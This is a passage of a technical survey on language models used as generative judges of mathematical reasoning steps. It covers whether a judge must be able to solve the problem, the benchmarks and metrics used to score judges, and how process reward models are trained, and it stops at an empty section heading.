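# Generative Judges of Reasoning Steps: Must a Judge Be Able to Solve the Problem?

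## What a generative step judge is, and the question about it

A generative step judge is a language model that reads a problem and another model's written reasoning, writes an analysis of that reasoning, and then marks the steps as correct or incorrect. Most work on these judges concerns mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it and people mostly agree on which steps are wrong.

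The written reasoning is called a *reasoning trace*. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, use the phrase for all the textual steps a model writes, including the last one, which states the answer. The model that wrote the trace is the *generator*, and the model that checks it is the *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, critic or evaluator. Often the judge has no known answer or reference solution to compare the trace with, a setting called reference-free judging. This is no great handicap if the judge can solve the problem itself, but if it can't, it is much less clear how far its verdicts can be trusted.

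### A counting problem

How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 6 or 8? Suppose a generator writes this trace:

> 1. The multiples of 6 below 100 run from 6 to 96, so there are 16 of them.
> 2. The multiples of 8 below 100 run from 8 to 96, so there are 12 of them.
> 3. 16 + 12 = 28, so 28 integers are divisible by 6 or 8.

Both counts and the addition are right, but the sum counts 24, 48, 72 and 96 twice because they are multiples of both 6 and 8. The correct answer is 24.

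A trace might overlook 96 in step 1 and report 15 multiples of 6. It would then find the 12 multiples of 8, subtract 4 for the numbers on both lists, and arrive at 15 + 12 − 4 = 23. The method is sound, and the only mistake is the count of 15, which should be 16.

A judge that only redoes the arithmetic catches the miscount, since 6 × 16 = 96 and 96 is below 100. The same check passes the double-counting trace from top to bottom, because every calculation in it is right. The fault lies in the word "so" in step 3. Two counts add up to the size of the combined list only if no number is on both lists, and to reject the step a judge has to ask what the sum stands for. A good written analysis of the double-counting trace would look something like this:

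> Step 1: 6 × 16 = 96 and 6 × 17 = 102, so 16 is right. Correct.
> Step 2: 8 × 12 = 96 and 8 × 13 = 104, so 12 is right. Correct.
> Step 3: The sum is 28, but 48 is divisible by both 6 and 8, so the sum counts it twice. The conclusion does not follow. Incorrect.

A poor analysis would have the same first two lines and then "Step 3: 16 + 12 = 28. Correct." For the miscounting trace the analysis can be shorter:

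> Step 1: 6 × 16 = 96, which is below 100, so there are 16 multiples and not 15. Incorrect.

The good analysis of the double count never works out the correct total. It shows that step 3 is wrong by finding one number that is on both lists. This is a *local check*, in which the judge decides whether a step follows from the problem statement and the earlier steps, without working out the rest of the solution. In *re-solving*, the judge finds its own answer, 24, and rejects the trace because the trace's answer is 28. Re-solving shows that something went wrong but not where. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the judge to inspect the solution step by step and not to re-solve it unless a small local derivation is needed, though the prompt also supplies the expected answer. By contrast, a prompt in *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) begins by asking the judge to solve the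 question independently.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) formally defines the local check. A judge is a function *h* that takes a problem *x* and the first ℓ steps of a trace, and returns YES if step ℓ is a valid inference from *x* and steps 1 to ℓ − 1, assuming those earlier steps are correct. Running *h* on the first step, then on the first two, and so on gives the position of the first NO, or ∞ if there is none. With an ideal *h*, this position is 3 for the double-counting trace and 1 for the miscounting trace. The last step of the miscounting trace would pass under the assumption that the earlier steps are correct, because 23 does follow from 15, 12 and 4. Uesato and colleagues use a different convention, labelling every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect.

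### Why judge the steps as well as the answer

Checking the final answers against an answer key would have shown that both traces were wrong, since neither 28 nor 23 is 24. But if the miscounting trace had also missed 96 when counting the numbers on both lists, it would have found 3 instead of 4 and computed 15 + 12 − 3 = 24. That answer is correct even though two of the counts behind it are wrong, so comparing it with the key would not reveal the errors.

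Solutions can reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step, and this happens more often on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems with the first wrong step marked. Among its solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step is 3.5% on the easiest of its four problem sets, 32.2% on the olympiad-level set OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This also happens outside mathematics. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether models reason faithfully from a text supplied to them, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. Sometimes the model relied on memorised knowledge that happened to agree with the text, and sometimes it corrected itself later.

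Such percentages can make the problem look worse than it is, because many wrong steps do no harm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorts 24 traces that reached a correct answer despite an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven had errors in supplementary claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the requested conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. The sample is small, and how to treat a self-corrected error depends heavily on the grading rubric, but these results are a reason to ask what a benchmark counts as a wrong step before drawing conclusions from its totals.

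The case for judging steps is simpler for proofs, because a proof has no short answer to check and the trace is all there is to judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses a judge prompt that lists grounds for rejection, including errors that redoing the arithmetic would not catch, such as a missing case, a theorem applied without checking its hypotheses, or a proof of something other than what the problem asked.

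Verdicts on steps have several uses, including training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces traces and receives a numerical reward for good ones. An outcome-level reward is zero until the end of the trace, so it shows that the model failed but not where, while a step-level reward arrives at the end of each step (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*). This difference can affect the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the correctness of its final answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with five worked examples in its prompt. Human raters found a wrong step in 19.8% of its solutions that reached the right answer. The figure was 3.5% for a version that imitated human-written solutions and used a step judge to choose among its samples. The raters disagreed a good deal (the first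 figure could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%), and the two versions differ in more than the judge.

Judges are also used to choose among candidate solutions. In the usual procedure, *best-of-N*, the generator writes N solutions and the judge's top-ranked one becomes the answer. This can help because a generator that fails on most attempts may still succeed on one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that, across all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for models, at least one attempt succeeds on 98.9% of the tasks. To reach that rate, a judge would have to pick a successful attempt every time there is one.

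The last use is evaluation. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should assess the reasoning traces themselves, because final-answer accuracy does little to show why a model succeeded or failed. They point out that models can also reach right answers through recall or shortcuts.

### From human labels to written analyses

The first step judges learned from human labels. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked for the first step with a major mistake. This yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI built a much larger dataset, PRM800K. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems, with each step marked positive, negative or neutral. The researchers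 showed labelers the correct final answer to help them sort out their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one path. So the human labels this field rests on were also made with access to a reference.

Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels to make a judge called a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a trace. For each step it output only a number, the probability that the step was correct, and the product of these probabilities was the score of the whole solution. When it chose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, its choice had the correct final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It did better than a judge trained only on whether final answers were right.

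A score-only judge has to reach its verdict in the single pass in which it reads the trace. It cannot stop to try 48. Language models can write, though, and in June 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied what happens if one simply prompts a strong model such as GPT-4 to assess an answer and explain itself. They called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Prompting alone turned out to be weak on mathematics, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models for the job. The change is easy to state in symbols. For a problem *x* and a solution *y*, the simplest judge they trained returns

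score = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*),

the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The generative version first samples a written analysis *v* from the model and then returns

score = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*).

Since an analysis can itself contain mistakes, they sampled 32 of them and averaged the scores.

One of their examples shows how writing out the reasoning can help a judge. In a word problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month *each*, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution overlooks "each" and takes the bundle to cost $8. A score-only judge gave this solution 0.999. The generative judge wrote out what the step should have contained, $20 for the two subscriptions less 20%, or $16, and its averaged score was 0.0015. The arithmetic in the faulty step is correct (80% of 10 is 8), so the error is similar to the double count. The example is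 hand-picked, though, and in another the generative judge rejects a faulty algebra step with a score of 0.438, not far below 0.5.

These judges wrote about the steps but gave one verdict on the whole solution. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained a generative process reward model, a judge that writes a long analysis and attaches a verdict to every step. They also found that when reasoning models without this training served as judges, some looped, some ran out of space, and some stopped checking the trace and began to solve the problem from scratch. Researchers still build score-only judges. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) presents one that assigns each partial trace a probability of being sound and places the error at the first step where that probability drops below one half.

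### Three senses in which judging might depend on solving

Lightman and colleagues noticed that their judge regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a low single-digit percentage of the time. Both models came from the same base GPT-4, so it seems that a model can recognise a solution it would hardly ever find. But the generator did sometimes solve these problems, the judge had learned from several hundred thousand human labels, and ranking one good solution first is a different task from ruling on each step. The strict question concerns problems on which the judge's *solve rate*, the share of attempts in which it reaches a solution working alone, is at or near zero. Given a trace for such a problem and no reference, does the judge still accept the correct steps and reject the wrong ones?

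Few experiments test whether a judge must be able to solve the problem. Most test whether judging "depends on" solving, which can mean three things. *Across models*, it means that models that solve more problems also judge more accurately. *Within one judge*, it means that the judge errs more often on problems it cannot solve than on those it can. *By intervention*, it means that the same judge's verdicts on the same traces improve when it is given the solution.

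None of these follows from another. Suppose one judge solves 40% of a problem set and misjudges 30% of the traces, a stronger one solves 80% and misjudges 10%, and each has the same error rate on problems it can solve as on those it can't. The better solver is then the better judge, but neither judge is more accurate on the problems it can solve. The stronger model may have had more training, which helped with both tasks. Suppose instead that, with the same solve rates, the weaker solver misjudges 5% of traces on problems it can solve and 15% on the rest, while the stronger one misjudges 10% and 30%. Each judges less accurately on problems it can't solve, yet the weaker solver errs on 11% of traces overall and the stronger on 14%.

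These senses of dependence can also diverge in real data. Lin and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges of final answers, not of steps. Better solvers were generally better judges, and every judge scored higher on the questions it had answered correctly itself. This looks like dependence in both of the first two senses, but the judges tended to accept whatever they read, so their scores rose and fell with the share of right answers among those they were judging. With the correctness of the judged answer held fixed, solving a question and judging it well were only weakly linked within a judge. The correlation was positive in all 33 combinations of judge and dataset, but below 0.3 in 25 of them and never above 0.5.

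Even if a judge does worse on problems it cannot solve than on problems it can, its inability to solve them may not be the cause. The problems it cannot solve are mostly hard ones, and *ProcessBench* finds that harder problems generally come with longer solutions. The judge could fail on them because there is more to read and the errors are harder to spot, and it might fail just as often if it knew the solution.

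Giving the judge a solution is the natural way to test that, but the result is harder to interpret than it looks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each in two orders. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when it reasoned in writing first, and in 3 when it had a reference answer. But in one of the failures they describe, the answers being compared misled GPT-4 on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. A solution can therefore help a judge that was already able to solve the problem, and in that case the improvement is not evidence about problems the judge can't solve.

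An intervention that changes nothing does not prove independence either, because the judge may have ignored what it received. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with conflicting ones and found that judges often relied on their own knowledge despite instructions to follow the reference. The result also depends on what the judge is given. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* points out that a reference answer does not help a judge find an error that left the answer intact. A judge told that the answer to the counting problem is 24 has one more reason to accept the trace that got there by 15 + 12 − 3.

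## How the accuracy of step judges is measured

Comparing a judge's accuracy on problems it can and can't solve requires a way to score its verdicts, which depends on the task. In the most detailed task, the judge labels every step as correct or incorrect. In a less detailed one, it identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. In the least detailed, it gives one verdict on the whole trace, and a trace counts as correct only if every step is correct.

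The tasks differ in how much credit a judge can get by luck. Suppose a judge reads the double-counting trace, rejects the correct count in step 1 and accepts the other two steps. Its verdict on the whole trace is right, because the trace contains an error. But it has named the wrong step as the first error, and only one of its three step labels is right.

### Steps that rest on an earlier error

Labelling every step requires a rule for what comes after a mistake. Take the miscounting trace, with its wrong count of 15 as step 1, its correct count of 12 as step 2 and its answer of 23 as step 3. The labels depend on the rule:

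| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step on its own (a local check) | wrong | right | right |
| A step that rests on an error is wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Everything from the first error on is wrong (Uesato and colleagues) | wrong | wrong | wrong |

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad solutions, counts a step as wrong if it contains an error or depends on one. This rule follows competition marking, where a solution earns full points only if all of it is correct.

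Under every rule the first error is in step 1. *ProcessBench* avoids the dispute by labelling only the first error, on the grounds that people will disagree about whether the later steps are correct. Once a trace has found *x* = 2 instead of *x* = 3, the algebra that follows can be valid even though the solution is already wrong.

The rule that Pandit and colleagues chose affects what a score on every step measures. A judge that catches an early mistake and tracks its consequences gets credit for each later step that depends on it. Another judge might catch the same mistake but assess each later step on its own, as a local check would, and lose credit for all of those steps. The prompt explains the rule, so this is a real failure to follow instructions, but the low score would reflect that failure more than weak mathematics. A missing case is awkward under any rule because, according to the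 guidelines for annotators, the trace has no text for that case and so no step to mark.

### Acceptance, detection and two ways to average them

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, flatters a judge that accepts too much whenever most steps are correct. Benchmarks therefore keep the correct and the wrong steps apart:

acceptance rate *A* = correct steps that the judge accepts ÷ all correct steps

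detection rate *D* = wrong steps that the judge rejects ÷ all wrong steps

balanced accuracy = (*A* + *D*) ÷ 2

balanced F1 = 2*AD* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

When the task is to find the first error, the same formulas apply to traces. *A* is then the share of error-free traces in which the judge reports no error, and *D* is the share of faulty traces in which it correctly identifies the first incorrect step.

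Suppose 80 of 100 steps are correct. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 72 of the 80 correct steps (an acceptance rate of 0.9) and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones (a detection rate of 0.5).

| Judge | *A* | *D* | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 0.0 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| Finds half the errors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 70% | 0.64 |

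Plain accuracy puts the judges two points apart, although one of them never finds an error.

A judge with a balanced F1 below 50 (papers usually multiply by 100) may still do as well as chance or better. A judge that accepts each step with probability *p*, whatever the step contains, has *A* = *p* and *D* = 1 − *p*. Its balanced accuracy is always 50%, but its balanced F1 is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.18 when *p* is 0.9. Llama-3.3-70B has a balanced F1 of 18.4 on the steps of *Hard2Verify*, but its balanced accuracy is 54.3%, slightly better than guessing. For finding the first error, chance is lower still, since a guess has to pick the right step out of about nine.

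The terminology is also confusing. *ProcessBench* calls balanced F1 "F1", a term that normally means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats the wrong step as the positive case, so its "recall" is the detection rate. Its "precision" is the share of rejected steps that are wrong, which depends on how common errors are. The judge that finds half the errors in the worked case also rejects 8 correct steps, so its precision is 10 out of 18, or 56%. If 50 of the 100 steps were wrong, the same judge would reject 25 wrong steps and 5 correct ones, and its precision would be 83%. Acceptance and detection rates are better for comparing judges, but they don't show how many false alarms to expect from a generator that seldom errs.

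### Three benchmarks with labelled steps

The 3,400 traces in *ProcessBench* come from twelve open-weight Qwen and Llama models working on problems from four public test sets. The models divided their text into steps inconsistently, so the researchers had one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide it again. Each trace then went to three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, who marked the first error. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of all traces during annotation, including those on which no three annotators agreed.

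The annotators only had to check the solutions, but they became slow and hesitant when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that people also find checking harder without a solution in mind. The labels are also less certain on hard problems. Among the traces that were kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free ones from GSM8K, but on only 47.8% of the faulty ones from Omni-MATH. Because the most disputed traces were removed, the benchmark probably makes finding errors look somewhat easier than it is. Its strength is its large number of real errors. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with a balanced F1 of 87.9, and GPT-4o scored 61.9.

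*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses errors inserted on purpose. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels, and it can show which kinds of error a judge tends to miss. The location of each error is known from the start, but the rewriting is not perfect. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the cases found just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. A larger worry, raised by Pandit and colleagues, is that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make by themselves. Another is that the benchmark counts redundancy as a flaw, so a judge loses points for accepting a step that is true but unnecessary.

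The benchmark's summary score, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two conventional F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. It can obscure a large gap between a judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, correctly classifies 95.5% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4o correctly classifies 82.9% and 58.2%. Their PRMScores are fairly close, at 60.0 and 66.8, but their balanced F1 works out to about 35 and 68.

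Judges can be rated without step labels by how well they choose among candidate answers, but there is no reason to expect this to track the accuracy of their step verdicts closely, because a right final answer gets credit however the trace reached it. Song and colleagues compared PRMScore with best-of-8 results for seven process reward models and found practically no relation (a rank correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but chose better answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest, 65.5. All seven best-of-8 results lie within 2.4 points of each other, so much of their order could be noise.

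*Hard2Verify* has only 80 problems, taken from recent, difficult competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them, containing 1,860 steps. Most of these solutions (78.5%) answer open-ended questions, typically requests for a proof. The 52 annotators spent over 500 hours in total on labelling. They had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and each went through three rounds of review.

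The annotators marked 780 steps as wrong because they were false, relied on an earlier error, or were not sufficiently justified. A judge may therefore agree with the annotators about the mathematics but disagree about how much justification a step needs. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are free of errors, so accepting one more or one fewer of these changes a judge's acceptance rate on error-free solutions by 2.4 points.

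### Scores on *Hard2Verify*

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges in 2025. The table gives some of their results, with the two rates in percent and the three tasks scored by balanced F1.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps detected | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
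| o3 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 57.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 97.4 | 47.7 | 64.0 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Strong and weak judges differ mostly in their detection rate, because the weak ones accept nearly every step. All the judges in the table are better at recognizing that a solution is faulty than at locating its first error.

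Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that outputs only scores, had a balanced F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5 between the same benchmarks. A good score on *ProcessBench* therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on *Hard2Verify*. It is hard to say why the scores fell, because *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, stronger generators and a stricter standard of justification. The 37.3 is also less reliable than the other scores, because the rates used to calculate it are consistent with a subset containing 82 faulty solutions rather than all 158.

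An evaluator can ask a generative judge for the first error directly, or ask it to label every step and take the first "no" as its answer. Pandit and colleagues tried both methods with 23 judges. Asking for all the labels raised balanced F1 for 12 of them and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5 from 69.7 to 75.7, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling each step makes a judge look more closely, which helps only if the judge is capable enough to benefit.

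Balanced accuracy shows more improvement than balanced F1, with gains for 19 of the 23 judges. The two measures disagree for Qwen3-8B, which mainly became more lenient when it had to label every step. The share of error-free solutions it accepted rose from 69% to 98%, but the share of faulty solutions in which it found the first error fell from 23% to 17%. As a result, its balanced accuracy rose by 11 points and its balanced F1 fell by 5.

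A judge's measured accuracy depends on its prompt, so a score applies to the judge and prompt together. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which tests smaller Qwen3 judges, finds that prompts optimised for *ProcessBench* or *Hard2Verify* do not transfer well to other benchmarks.

Later models have not raised the top score. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 when labelling every step with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5. They also tested a prompt of their own that asks for a list of defects instead of a label for each step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 with this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 69.4. Gemini 2.5 had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, but the difference may be due to the change of prompt rather than a weaker model. A judge that lists defects may well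 name the original mistake and leave out the steps that rest on it, and the benchmark counts each of those as a miss. The margins of error for most single judges are also wide, from 3 to 7 points either way, so the scores do not reliably rank the models around 70.

With the same prompt, Opus 4.6 scored lower (58.4) on DeltaBench, a collection of long traces from science, coding and general reasoning. Good results on olympiad proofs may therefore not hold elsewhere.

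### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can do well on some tasks without checking any steps. If a judge always knew the final answer, it could accept every trace that reached it and reject the others. Judging whole traces in *ProcessBench* this way, it would accept all the error-free ones. It would reject 200 of the 207 faulty traces from GSM8K, for a balanced F1 of 98. In Omni-MATH, many faulty traces reach the right answer, so it would reject 500 of the 759 faulty traces, but it would still score 79.

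This is one reason to ask for the location of the error, which a judge cannot determine from the final answer alone. Asking for the location is only a partial safeguard, because a judge that has recalled or computed the answer can use it to detect that there is an error, and many of the errors in *ProcessBench* are in the first few steps, which makes them easier to guess.

Open-ended problems protect better against memorization, because they often have no short answer to recall. Pandit and colleagues chose them so that a judge could not benefit from having seen the question or the answer in training. But the official solutions to their problems were public by the summer of 2025, so a judge trained after that might have seen the proofs and could compare a trace with what it has memorized. Because such a judge would in effect have a reference solution, its score would be weak evidence of how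 well it judges solutions to problems it can't solve.

A correct verdict can also rest on a mistaken objection. The published results for *Hard2Verify* allow an estimate of how often the objection is in the wrong place. When GPT-5 labelled every step, its rates correspond to rejecting 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but the first step it rejected was the first actual error in only 107 of them. In the other 41, more than a quarter of its correct rejections, GPT-5 either objected too early or missed the first error and objected to a later step. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in 62 of its 143 correct rejections. The judges may have made other, sound objections to some of these solutions, but a score for whole solutions gives full credit either way.

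A judge can find the wrong step and still give a bad reason for rejecting it. For example, it could reject step 3 of the double-counting trace on the mistaken grounds that 16 + 12 is 26, and every measure described so far would count this as a success. Wang and colleagues point out that their own scoring does not take the explanations into account.

Checking the explanations is harder, and there is little evidence on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven judges choose the better of two answers and explain why. A separate model then checked whether the explanations for correct choices identified the relevant difference. On a set of hard items, they did so for 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct choices and 92% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The samples are tiny (the 44% could be anywhere from 11% to 78%), and choosing between answers differs from checking steps.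 The model that checked the explanations also erred towards rejecting good ones, so the true figures may be higher.

Some explanations seem to contain useful information. After a panel of judges found defects in 877 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a high-school competition, Wang and colleagues had the generator try each problem again. Its answers were right 71.2% of the time when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when it was also told what was wrong with them and how serious the defects were.

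### Proofs graded from 0 to 7

Olympiad graders usually give the whole proof a grade from 0 to 7 rather than label its steps, and several benchmarks test how well judges reproduce such grades. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 human-graded proofs in four classes of roughly equal size: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) uses 429 graded proofs from an earlier collection called ProofBench. It also uses VerProofArena, a set of 204 proofs from three 2025 competitions that people labelled only as correct or incorrect.

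A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) defines only four grades. A 7 is for a complete and rigorous proof, even if it includes abandoned false starts. A 6 is for a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps, a 1 is for substantial progress, and a 0 is for anything less.

Turning these grades into a yes or no requires deciding whether a 6 passes. Mahdavi and colleagues count it as correct. A judge prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* allows no gaps or unjustified claims, so a 6 should fail. The choice can change a judge's score a good deal. Suppose each class in IMO-GradingBench has 250 proofs, and a judge accepts the correct and almost correct ones and rejects the rest. If "almost correct" counts as correct, the judge's balanced F1 is 100. If it counts as incorrect, the judge has wrongly accepted 250 of 750 faulty proofs, and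 its balanced F1 is 80.

The lenient cutoff is a particular problem for step judges. A judge that finds the small error that lost a proof its seventh point, and rejects the proof because of it, has done what a step judge should do, but the rejection is scored as a mistake. Among low-scoring proofs, one that lacks a single key lemma gets the same label as one that is nonsense from the first line, so accepting either lowers the judge's score by the same amount.

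Graded proofs also contain shortcuts that let a judge guess the grade without checking the reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues tried a crude rule on the 292 test proofs of another set. The rule rejects every proof for a problem that mentions a triangle, and accepts any other proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row. It was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs than other models did, often separate sections with hyphens. VerProofArena may have a similar weakness, since Gemini wrote most of its correct proofs.

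To catch judges that rely on such cues, Mahdavi and colleagues added problems with known final answers, each with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then trained a judge on human-labelled proofs. Its precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) rose from 23% to 54% on VerProofArena, but only from 60% to 63% on the problems with known answers, which is within the noise. They suspect that the judge mostly learned to recognise signs of a poor proof, such as missing justifications, and became little better at following the mathematics.

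The reliability of the human labels limits all of these measurements. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several mathematicians independently graded answers to the same 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. A judge's measured accuracy on the logic of a proof may well depend, therefore, on which expert labeled it.

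## How generative step judges are built and trained

Many of the judges in these benchmarks are general-purpose models following a prompt. Others are smaller models, mostly between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, that researchers trained to judge steps. Training requires labelled steps. Some of the labels come from models that had to finish the problem, so those models' solving ability can affect what the judge learns.

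### From a step to a score

A step judge typically receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question. For step 3 of the double-counting trace, it would see the question about 6 and 8, the counts of 16 and 12, and the claim that 28 integers qualify. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) run their judges once per step. ThinkPRM, the judge that Khalifa and colleagues trained, instead receives the whole trace and comments on its steps in order in a single text. This avoids repeated passes, but the verdicts can influence each other. Once ThinkPRM had called one step wrong, it became more likely to call later steps wrong too.

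How a trace is divided into steps also affects the judge's performance. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. Xiong and colleagues trained generators to mark off their own steps, each with a single purpose. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average number of steps from 9.6 to 6.0. A judge trained on these longer steps scored 36.2 on *ProcessBench*, while one trained on traces split at blank lines scored 31.0.

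The judge then writes its analysis, which in R-PRM follows a fixed list: what the earlier steps did, what the current step is trying to do, where its data come from, whether it is consistent with the earlier steps, and whether its calculation is right. In the double-count example, the data check would trace 16 and 12 back to steps 1 and 2, and the calculation check would confirm 28. The judge would find the error only by asking what the step is trying to count, so the list helps a judge that can answer that question.

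One published example shows how the analysis can go beyond the text of the step. The problem defines an emirp as an integer that gives a prime when its digits are reversed, and asks for the smallest two-digit prime that is not an emirp. The answer is 19, because reversing it gives 91, which is 7 × 13. The generator identified 19 as prime but moved on to 23 without checking the reversal. It then correctly found that 32 is not prime and answered 23. Two score-only judges gave this step 0.99 and 0.86. R-PRM gave it 0.05 because, according to She and colleagues, it went back and tested 19. R-PRM found the omission by doing a part of the solution that the generator had skipped, which is more than a purely local check. However, the example is hand-picked, and the missing part was easy.

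After the analysis comes a verdict word, usually "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues used the probability of "Yes" alone as the score. The common method, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out as a formula, compares it with the probability of "No":

score = *p*(Yes) ÷ (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No))

If "Yes" has probability 0.60 and "No" 0.20, the score is 0.75. Khalifa and colleagues note that in practice the scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. This is unsurprising, because once the analysis has reached a conclusion, the verdict word mostly repeats it. Most of the judge's uncertainty comes from which analysis it happens to write.

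For that reason step judges often average over several analyses, as Zhang and colleagues did for whole solutions. With *K* analyses *v*₁ to *v*_K of step ℓ,

score of step ℓ = (1/*K*) × Σ *p*(Yes | problem, steps 1 to ℓ, *v*_k),

where *p* is the two-way probability just defined. Suppose three analyses of the double count give 0.98, 0.96 and 0.04, because only the last one notices the overlap. The average is 0.66. It records the disagreement, but with the usual threshold of 0.5 the judge still accepts the step.

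The benefit of averaging varies widely. R-PRM's score on *ProcessBench* rose from 62.8 with two analyses to 67.6 with four. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a 7-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 75.2 with one analysis to 80.5 with eight. A StepWiser judge of the same size rose only from 60.5 to 61.8. Xiong and colleagues suspect that voting can do little to improve yes-or-no verdicts, but GenPRM's verdicts are also yes or no. StepWiser's training method is a likelier reason. Xiong and colleagues observed that it quickly made the judge's sampled responses so alike that all four often reached the same verdict. Although they took measures against this, some of the uniformity may have remained.

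### From step scores to a trace score

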